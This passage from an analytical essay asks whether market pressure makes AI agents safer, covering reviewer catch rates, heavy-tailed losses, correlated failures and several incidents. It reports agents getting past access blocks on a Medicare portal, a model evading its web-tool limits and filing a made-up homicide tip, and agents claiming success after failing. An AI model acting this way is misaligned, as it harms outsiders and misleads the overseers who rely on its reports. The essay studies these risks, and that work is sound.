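where 1 marks the old model and 2 the new one. With a catch rate of 90%, the new model has to make fewer than a tenth as many errors to guarantee an improvement. With 17%, it only has to make fewer than 83% as many.

A fall from 90% to 5% is an extreme case. In Wolfe's search experiment, participants still caught 70% of the targets after targets became 50 times rarer. But they had to look at every image, while an agent's user can switch the prompts off, which can reduce the catch rate to zero in a day.

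Complacency is therefore a weak argument against self-correction for coding agents whose users click through permission prompts, but a stronger one where trained staff now check every decision carefully, for instance in a hospital or a benefits office. A manager there who sees the error rate fall and cuts review time could undo most of the better model's improvement.

### When software replaces the reviewer

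Anthropic's change of default supports the case for self-correction. The company found that a safeguard was weak, replaced it with one that tested better, and stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers extra for the new one. It had commercial reasons, since customers dislike interruptions and business teams that adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

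The automated check also weakens the link between better models and worse supervision. Its catch rate in the experiment did not change with session length. If that holds in everyday use, uncaught errors will fall almost in proportion to p.

The same change makes it easier to leave agents alone. Anthropic advertises that its models are now more practical to run for hours on large tasks, and the self-driving company Nuro has them work overnight. The chances for an accident therefore rise along with the catch rate. In the experiment, the share of dangerous commands that got through fell from 86.4% to 11%, so agents could attempt almost eight times as many before the damage returned to its old level. Going by the flagged sessions, they could attempt only about 2.6 times as many.

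A 25% rise in output would use up little of either margin, so the change has probably reduced harm so far. But the margin could disappear within a few years if people keep giving agents more work at the rates seen in 2026 and neither p nor c improves further.

Someone also has to notice if the automated check stops working well. Bainbridge raised this problem about alarm systems, and it is harder to solve when users no longer see individual actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Ordinary approval prompts would add little protection, since testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands the check had missed. A person has to review such changes another way, for example by reading a plan before the agent starts.

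Microsoft has proposed that agents refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Fewer prompts should let people pay more attention to each one, but Yan's results show that this isn't enough. People approved nearly half of the oversteps even after a model had filtered out many of the routine actions.

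Giving the reviewer a specific reason for doubt may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers based on the judgement of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

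Adding reviewers catches more errors only if their judgements are combined in the right way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not where individuals missed more than half of the rare cases. Three independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would catch only about 5% by majority vote. If any one of them could block a command, they would catch about 35%, but with more false alarms.

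### Measuring the catch rate

A company can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, notifies the screener afterwards, and records how many each screener finds. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

Planted errors can also keep people alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that students detected more of the real rare targets when the researchers added planted ones. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so a company that plants only wrong refund amounts should not expect staff to get better at noticing refunds to the wrong customer.

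The retailer from the first section could plant 100 wrongful refusals among its agent's decisions over a few months, without letting any reach customers. If staff caught 60 of them, their catch rate for that kind of error would be about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. Finding 100 real errors instead, at a failure rate of 0.25%, would mean rechecking about 40,000 claims.

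## Allowing for rare, very large losses

A company can plant errors to measure its catch rate, but it has no comparable way to measure its average loss (L). Averaging the cost of past accidents works for the retailer's wrongly refused refunds, which all cost about $200. It fails when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the expected total, because most companies' records contain none of those losses.

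### Why past accidents understate the average

Suppose an agent can go wrong in two ways:

| | Ordinary error | Catastrophic error |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500 | $1 billion |
| Frequency | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 10 billion tasks |
| Expected cost per task | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Expected number in a year of a million tasks | 100 | 0.0001 |

Each task has an expected cost of $0.15, and the catastrophic error accounts for two thirds of it. But a firm that runs a million tasks a year has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing that error in a given year, and a 99.5% chance of avoiding it for 50 years. It will record about 100 accidents a year at $500 each, although the true L is about $1,500.

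If 10,000 such firms each estimated their cost per task from one year of accidents, nearly all of them would estimate about five cents. A firm that had suffered the catastrophe that year would estimate about $1,000, and none would estimate the true expected cost of 15 cents. Even if the firms pooled their records, there would be a 37% chance that the year included no catastrophe.

Real losses come in many sizes, and analysts often describe them with a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α). When α is above 1, the worst fraction q of errors accounts for this share of the expected loss:

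**share = q^(1 − 1/α)**

If α is 2, the worst 1% of errors cause 10% of the expected loss. If α is 1.2, they cause 46%, and the worst 0.01% alone cause 22%. A company with records of 100 small accidents has little evidence about whether the same pattern holds for losses up to a thousand times larger.

This weakens the feedback that self-correction depends on. Customers complain about the errors they experience, so a developer who responds to complaints will mostly fix frequent errors. In the example, suppose a better model removes 90% of the ordinary errors but not the catastrophic one. Complaints fall by 90%, but the expected cost falls by only 30%, from 15 cents to 10.5.

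That calculation assumes the two errors have separate causes, but they often share one. An agent that guesses which storage volume it is deleting may delete several empty test volumes before it deletes a live database. If the developer trains the agent not to guess, both kinds of accident become rarer. The harmless cases can also serve as warnings, though somebody has to act on them. Railway had such a warning when another customer lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did.

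Lawmakers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma."

### How much a clean record proves

A company that has never had a serious accident can still work out how much its record proves. If an agent fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that

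**p < 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, a company can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to show it. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need about three million clean runs. For the catastrophic error in the example, it would need 30 billion, which would take 30,000 years at a million tasks a year.

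Older industries have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without such an error to show by testing alone that they had met this target. They therefore also analyse how each part could fail and add backups.

The rule also favors the company because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A company that runs 30 tasks 100 times each has 3,000 runs but learns little about a 31st kind of task. A new model or new permissions can also make the old runs a poor guide, so a company that upgrades every few months may never build up a long record that still applies.

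These limits help explain why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They call safety violations "a *tail phenomenon*", because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause catastrophic harm in the other 1% and still have a good average. They therefore treat safety as a separate, hard constraint that allows no decline.

Their separate safety score is itself an average:

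**safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × mean severity)**

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks therefore scores 0.975, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 2.5% of tasks. Because severity is capped at 1, even the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, whereas the catastrophic error in the example costs two million times as much as the ordinary one. An agent with no violations in the airline test's 130 runs could still have a serious-violation rate as high as about 2.3%.

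### When many agents fail at once

A loss can also be large because one fault affects many users of the same system at once, which is called correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an agent destroying their customer records. If the failures are independent, about one firm loses its records each year. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault causes every failure, they will probably go centuries without an accident and then all lose their records on the same day.

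Correlation leaves p unchanged, because the expected number of failures is one a year in both cases, but it raises L when simultaneous failures cause larger losses than separate ones. This can happen, for instance, when every firm needs the same recovery specialists or when customers can't switch to a competitor that is still working. Correlation also removes a source of learning, since no firm fails early enough to warn the others.

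Using different models would help if they made different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

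Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked people at random. Part of the gap is legitimate, because any competent recruiter would have rejected some applicants as a poor fit for the job.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a stronger effect in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A formula from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, shows what this means for someone who averages several models:

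**variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²**

Here σ² is the variance of one model's error, ρ is the average correlation between models' errors, and N is the number of models. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models' estimates reduces the variance by only 15%. Averaging the estimates of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53%.

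Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. In a simulated market, adding more AI traders kept an asset's price closer to its value when the models had accurate information about that value. When the models read eight pieces of commentary that all wrongly described the stated value as 25–30% too high, the pricing error in an all-AI market was five to seven times its usual size.

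The evidence for the capability trend is thin, because seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs. The false commentary was planted, so it resembles an attack more than an accident, although a false report could spread without anyone intending harm. The first simulation supports a point about decisions such as hiring and lending in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper argues that a quick comparison with farming, where relying on a single crop species increases the risk of total crop failure, doesn't show that shared algorithms are bad.

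None of these studies measured destructive actions by agents. Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks even suggests that accidents would be less correlated, because an agent that makes mistakes at random won't make them for every customer at the same moment. Correlated accidents are more likely when something affects every agent at once, such as a faulty update or a change in the data they all read. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, gives another example, the withdrawal of a widely used model, which could change the risks of many businesses together.

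### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-documented recent example of such a fault came from security software, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software that watches a company's computers for signs of attack, and crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*), but many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

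CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a detection feature the company added in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first live updates accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the July updates was the first to require a particular value there. When the software tried to read the missing input, the whole computer crashed, because the software ran in the core of the operating system.

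The feature had passed a stress test and several live deployments, but none of them included the condition that caused the crash. Counting the successful runs would therefore have made the feature look safer than it was. CrowdStrike also did not release the update in stages. Delta Air Lines later alleged in court that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage affected about a quarter of them, which lost an average of $44 million each. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and six airlines about $860 million. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber insurance to cover only 10–20% of the total. The estimate, published five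 days after the outage, leaves out losses to smaller firms, foreign companies and stranded passengers.

CrowdStrike itself paid much less. Its *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts filed in March 2026, lists incident expenses of $60 million in one financial year and $118 million in the next, after expected insurance payments. Together, these expenses equal about 3% of Parametrix's estimate. They exclude the concessions CrowdStrike gave customers to keep their business and any damages courts may still award. Its insurers cover the small settlements it offered some customers.

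Contracts are one reason for the gap. A commentator quoted by Security Management said that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer that wins in court may recover less than it spends on the case. Gizmodo reported that Delta cancelled 7,000 flights in the CrowdStrike outage and put its loss at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike said the judge in Delta's lawsuit acknowledged a liability cap in the two companies' contract, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*.

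The lawsuits have gone mostly CrowdStrike's way:

| Who sued | What happened |
|---|---|
| Delta | In May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass; the sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026 |
| Airline passengers | A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides such claims; their appeal was pending in March 2026 |
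| Investors who alleged that CrowdStrike had misled them | A federal court dismissed their case in January 2026, and they did not appeal |
| Shareholders suing the directors in federal court in Texas | They dropped their case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026) |

Some customers may have recovered more than these cases suggest. A cyber insurer told a court that third parties had already fully compensated United Airlines for its losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has an interest in saying so, since it is trying to avoid paying United.

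CrowdStrike's shares closed at about $343 on the day before the outage and lost roughly a third of their value over the next two weeks. They later recovered. 24/7 Wall St. valued the company at about $235 billion in November 2026, which is more than $900 for each share held before the four-for-one split in July 2026.

Too few customers left to stop CrowdStrike from growing. In June 2026 the company reported "continued strong retention". By the end of October its annual recurring revenue had reached $6.26 billion, 27% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). These totals don't measure how many of the worst-hit customers left, since new sales can offset departures.

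CrowdStrike corrected the fault within weeks by adding the missing checks, starting to release such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when they receive them. These repairs can count as evidence for self-correction, since the company had a reputation to protect, but they came only after billions of dollars in losses, most of which fell on others.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

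Making companies pay for the accidents they cause does not always prevent those accidents either. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million of its own money in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, described the cause in a 2013 order.

Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the missed server. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without recording that earlier ones had gone through. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

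Knight bore almost all of the loss. It also paid a $12 million penalty, needed a $400 million rescue that left its existing shareholders with a small part of the company, and merged with a rival in 2013. Few companies have had a stronger financial reason to avoid an accident, but nobody at Knight had recognised that this one could happen, and a company that expects to pay for all its errors can still neglect a kind it has never seen.

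### Limiting the largest possible loss

The best reply is that a company can make a rare loss smaller without knowing how likely it is. The account that took on Knight's unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that would stop the orders. An automatic stop could have prevented most of the loss, whatever the chance of a missed server.

In the two-error example, suppose the firm caps the cost of any single error at $1 million. The catastrophic error then adds a hundredth of a cent to the expected cost of each task instead of 10 cents. The total falls from 15 cents to just over 5, and the firm can again estimate L well from its own records.

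Spending limits do this for payments, and tested backups and delayed deletion do it for data. Staged releases limit how many machines a shared fault reaches. If CrowdStrike had sent its July update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Companies can often concentrate such controls on a few actions, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible.

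*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that redundancy, error detection and reversible actions reduce only the risk that agents don't share, and that companies can reduce the shared risk only by changing the structure that creates it. This argument relies on models with invented parameters. In practice, if somebody notices a shared fault in time, a 48-hour undo period like Railway's could protect a thousand customers as well as it protects one, but backups made by the same faulty system would not protect them.

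Defenders of self-correction can also point out that, as of December 2026, no publicly documented agent accident appears to have cost close to $1 billion. That is somewhat reassuring, and it is a reason not to treat the invented catastrophe above as a forecast. But if agents have been in wide use for about two years, then by the rule of three, this record excludes only rates above about 1.5 such accidents a year. For most of that time, agents also had access to less money and fewer systems than they do now.

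A better starting point for the estimate is the most damage an agent's permissions allow. A refund agent that can pay out at most $500 per claim and $20,000 per day cannot cause a billion-dollar loss through refunds, however often it errs. If it can also edit the customer database, the estimate has to include the loss of that database.

Limits on individual agents don't cap the total loss when many agents share a fault. Judging by Meta's figures, about 2.5 million people use Muse every day. If one bad update made each of their agents place a single unwanted $200 order, the orders would total $500 million, even though each one looked normal. Shops could cancel or refund many of them, but only a limit across all the agents would stop the orders while they were still going out.

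## Identifying who bears the loss

Spending limits and undo periods cost a company money or inconvenience it, and its incentive to adopt them depends on how much of the loss from an accident it would otherwise bear. Anyone judging whether market pressure will make an agent safer therefore has to work out who bears the loss and how much falls on each of them.

| Who bears the loss | Example | What they can do about it |
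|---|---|---|
| Seller of the agent | Refunds to the buyer, urgent repairs | Change the agent |
| Buyer of the agent | Deleted data, staff time | Restrict the agent, demand a fix or switch |
| The buyer's own customers | A refund wrongly refused | Complain or leave, if they notice the error |
| Strangers | A letter demanding someone else's debt | Very little, since they have no business to withdraw |

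The seller and the buyer control the agent, so losses that fall on them give them a direct reason to prevent accidents. The buyer's customers can only shift some of their loss back to the buyer or seller. The car-rental firms hurt by the PocketOS deletion were in this position because they had not chosen the coding agent that deleted their bookings.

How the loss is divided depends on the error as well as the agent. If a coding agent deletes the buyer's unfinished program, the buyer bears nearly the whole loss. If the same agent publishes the buyer's customer list, most of the loss falls on the customers. An estimate should therefore divide the loss separately for each serious kind of error.

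### A precaution that nobody buys

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Suppose a debt-collection firm uses an AI agent to send letters, and some go to people who owe nothing. These errors cause $100 of harm per thousand letters on average. The firm bears $20 of that in handling complaints, and the people wrongly contacted bear the other $80. Checking each address against a second record would prevent all the errors and cost $30 per thousand letters.

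The check is worth running, because it prevents $100 of harm for $30. But the firm would spend $30 to save itself $20, so it would lose $10. The seller can't solve the problem by building the check into the agent and charging $30 more, since the firm would pay at most $20 for it. A rival seller who left the check out would win the contract.

The two tests are:

**worth taking: cost < harm prevented**

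**worth buying: cost < harm prevented × share that falls on the buyer and seller**

The check costs 30% of the harm it prevents, but the buyer and seller together bear only 20% of that harm, so they would lose money by paying for it. If the check cost only $15, the firm would buy it, and strangers would be protected for free. Market pressure can therefore protect outsiders when a precaution is cheap or when the same fault also hurts the buyer. In this example, it fails for precautions that cost between $20 and $100.

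Suppose instead that $50 of the harm fell on the lenders who hired the firm, and that each dollar they lost cost the firm 30 cents in refunds and cancelled contracts. The firm's own loss would rise from $20 to $35, enough to justify the check. The lenders don't have to recover their whole loss to give the firm this incentive, but they do have to notice the loss and be able to hire another firm.

The firm that buys the agent can also gain from an error. Some people who receive a wrong letter may pay just to be left alone. If the firm keeps that money, it bears less of the harm and could make a net gain, so a more accurate agent would reduce its income.

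### Why bargaining rarely helps

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that victims and the people who harm them could in principle solve such problems by bargaining. The people who would receive the wrong letters could offer the firm $15 towards checking addresses, to avoid $80 of harm. The firm would pay the other $15 and save $20. If the law instead entitled the victims to full compensation, the firm would face the whole $100 loss and pay for the check itself. The firm checks addresses in either case, provided that bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which rights. Coase stressed that in practice bargaining often costs too much.

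With agents, the main obstacle is that people don't know they are victims until the error has happened. Everyone who might receive a wrong letter would have to negotiate with every firm that might send one. Split among a thousand recipients, the $80 comes to eight cents each, which isn't worth the time to read an offer. Each person would also be better off letting the others pay. A firm that expected such payments might even threaten to be careless.

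Bargaining is more practical when the possible victims are few and easy to identify. Shops that provide a special checkout for agents have a chance to set terms before anything goes wrong. But agents can easily bypass that checkout by buying through a shop's ordinary pages, as most agents in Forter's figures now do.

In two incidents from the summer of 2026, the victims were public bodies that had no dealings with the agent and didn't know it was coming. In both, the developer was also the user, so no buyer suffered a loss that could have prompted a complaint.

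### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account based on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that the agency Services Australia runs.

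Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) of 24 September that the agent then ran into repeated blocks, found a way around them and gained access to both public and non-public files. Some accounts date the incident to 18 June and others to 19 June, probably because it was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia and still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. Albanese said he knew of no individual affected by the breach, although the investigation was still under way.

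The known damage was therefore mainly the exposure of internal files and the work of investigating it. Australian taxpayers paid for much of that work. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check the weakness, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government added to the delay, but OpenAI accounted for far more of it.

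Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of mailbox. On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have contacted government officials directly. Kwon said the company would now report data security incidents immediately and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents found capable of unauthorised actions.

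### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One of those pages, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public.

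Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. No detective is known to have spent time on it before then. The spam marking, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's safeguards or its customers, prevented a more serious loss, such as hours of work on a false lead or suspicion falling on an innocent person.

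According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". News reports put the delay at two months, but by these dates it was almost twelve weeks, about as long as in the Medicare case.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
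| Agent's action | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
| Developer knew about it | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer told the victim | 10 September | 7 October |
| From action to notification | 83 days | 81 days |
| Public announcement | 24 September, by the prime minister | 9 October, by Anthropic and the police |

Anthropic disclosed the tip and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the impact of all these cases "minimal".

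Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", and said it was changing how it trains its models. A Korean forum post on the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the cases described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some of those cases, but acknowledged that it could not rely on them alone because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

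### Whether these were accidents

Both incidents count as agent accidents because each agent was working on a task its developer had set and nothing suggests an attack or a hostile aim.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify. OpenAI said it had discovered the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity", according to a BBC report cited in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Developers use "misaligned" to describe unacceptable conduct as well as a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic, for example, called Claude's actions "misaligned" in a separate group of cybersecurity incidents, although the models had kept working on the exercises Anthropic had given them. The Medicare agent also seems to have been looking for the data its users wanted, so its conduct can be both misaligned, in the sense of unacceptable, and an accident.

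The Philadelphia tip looks more like the result of vague instructions and poor judgement than of "persistence", which Anthropic gives as the cause of most of the behaviour in its report. Persistence means that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. No restriction blocked the tip form, and the model could have chosen a harmless task on that page or none at all. Most people would have recognised a made-up witness statement in a murder case as destructive without a rule against it.

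The victims' losses are the same however the accidents are classified, but the classification affects the forecast. Greater capability should help a model recognise that it shouldn't practise on a police form, while stopping when it is blocked also takes training in restraint.

### Whether publicity can replace customers

A defender of self-correction can reply that outsiders have some power. They can go to the press, parliaments can summon executives, and customers may lose trust in a company that harms other people. The two cases support this reply. Most of the harm fell on outsiders, yet OpenAI apologised and changed its procedures, and Anthropic gave up a useful way of testing its models.

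The debt-collection example shows how strong such pressure has to be. The check costs $10 more than it would save the firm. Suppose the $100 of expected harm comes from a 1% chance of a single $10,000 accident. If every such accident became public, the bad publicity from each would have to cost the firm more than $1,000 to make the check worth buying. If only one in ten became public, the bad publicity from each public accident would have to cost the firm more than $10,000.

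The chance of exposure therefore matters as much as the size of the scandal, and in both cases the developer largely controlled that chance. Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police appears to have known about the incidents until the developers told them. The companies deserve some credit for searching their records and notifying the victims, but a smaller company might never have found the problem. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, warned that if a leading AI laboratory can't see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

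A company may also find an incident and keep quiet. OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, but the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to stay silent, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Publicity can make silence more attractive, because a company that hides an accident may avoid bad headlines.

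Powerful victims also get publicity more easily. A prime minister can telephone Altman, and a police department can issue a statement that national newspapers will print, but someone who receives another person's debt letter can do neither. Both incidents drew wide attention although they did little known damage, and thousands of wrong letters could do more harm without making the news. This reply is therefore more convincing for striking accidents that affect powerful institutions than for small losses spread over many people.

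### Customers or governments

The visible pressure on OpenAI came from the Australian government. Before Kwon apologised, Albanese had announced a taskforce, referred the incident to the parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. White describes the new measures as an attempt to restore the confidence of consumers as well as officials, so worry about customers may have contributed. But nothing in the public timeline indicates that customers forced the change by leaving.

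Anthropic's response is harder to explain. It announced the suspension in its own report on 9 October, before it had faced much public criticism over these cases, which is evidence that the correction was voluntary. But it had already briefed the White House, and its envoy had appeared before the same Australian committee three days earlier. The company may have acted out of concern for safety, to protect its reputation with customers or to get ahead of regulators, and the timing doesn't show which.

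Governments also asked for more than the companies had offered. Albanese said the Medicare incident would inform Australia's planned law on AI standards. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that a White House task force told AI companies that disclosing unauthorised behaviour by agents was "not optional". That claim comes from a small news site and needs confirmation.

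A parliamentary hearing can influence a company without creating a legal duty, but partly because it could lead to a law. If legislators promised never to regulate AI agents, executives would have less reason to take their questions seriously. The Medicare case is therefore better evidence that ordinary institutions can bring AI under control than that customers and better models will do so alone.

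The companies' changes also differ in whom they protect. Immediate reporting should help future victims limit the damage, but it doesn't prevent the first error. Switching off the internet prevents accidents on real websites during Anthropic's internal evaluations, but it doesn't protect against customers' agents that fill in forms on the same sites every day. It could also make the tests less realistic, which was already a weakness of Anthropic's automated tests. Better training could protect strangers wherever people use the model, so its effect on customers' agents is the most important to measure.

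## Checking whether customers can detect and punish unreliable agents

Strangers have no business to withdraw from a careless seller, but buyers do. Market pressure should therefore work best when the buyer bears the whole loss, for instance when a coding agent deletes its own user's files. Even then, the seller loses a customer only if the customer can do four things:

- notice that the agent has failed;
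- trace the failure to the agent, and not to a vague instruction or another company's software;
- compare products well enough to find a more reliable one;
- switch to it at a bearable cost.

Some customers drop out at every step. If 80% of those affected manage each one, only 41% (0.8^4) leave.

Agents make several of these steps harder than usual. Some report success after failing, so their users don't look for damage. Tracing an accident is difficult because several companies may have contributed to it, as in the PocketOS deletion.

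A seller may still feel pressure even if only some customers leave. How many must leave depends on how much the seller saves by being careless.

### Hidden quality and reputation

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so average quality falls and buyers lower their offers.

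The same could happen with agents. Suppose a reliable agent is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while an unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $20. If half the agents on sale are reliable and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value of $70. Sellers of reliable agents can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, and buyers who realise this will pay no more than $40. Sellers of reliable agents can stay only if buyers believe at least two thirds of agents are reliable.

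The usual reply is that sellers want repeat business. Two other economists, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, worked out in 1981 when this is enough. Buyers pay extra to a seller with a good record, and the seller keeps quality high to go on earning the extra. Say that such a seller charges $90 for the reliable agent and makes $10 a month from each customer. It could secretly supply the unreliable agent instead and save $60 a month until its customers found out and left. Honesty pays if

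**monthly profit from honesty > monthly saving from cheating × ((1 + r)^T − 1)**

where T is the number of months before customers find out and r is the monthly rate at which the seller discounts future income. With r at 1%, the right-hand side is $0.60 if customers find out within a month and $7.61 if they take a year. After about 15 months it passes $10, and cheating pays.

The formula assumes that every customer who finds out leaves. Any who stayed would each still bring in $70 a month, so at least six in seven would have to leave to deter the seller, even if customers found out immediately. The threat of losing customers works better when reliability is cheap. If the reliable agent cost only $40 to supply, losing two in seven customers (29%) would be enough, so the 41% in the earlier example would deter the seller.

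Reputation protects buyers best against errors that show up quickly and cost little to prevent. A buyer who runs 100 tasks a month would wait more than eight years, on average, to see an error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Buyers can shorten the wait by telling each other about accidents, as a Replit customer did publicly in July 2025.

### The Replit deletion

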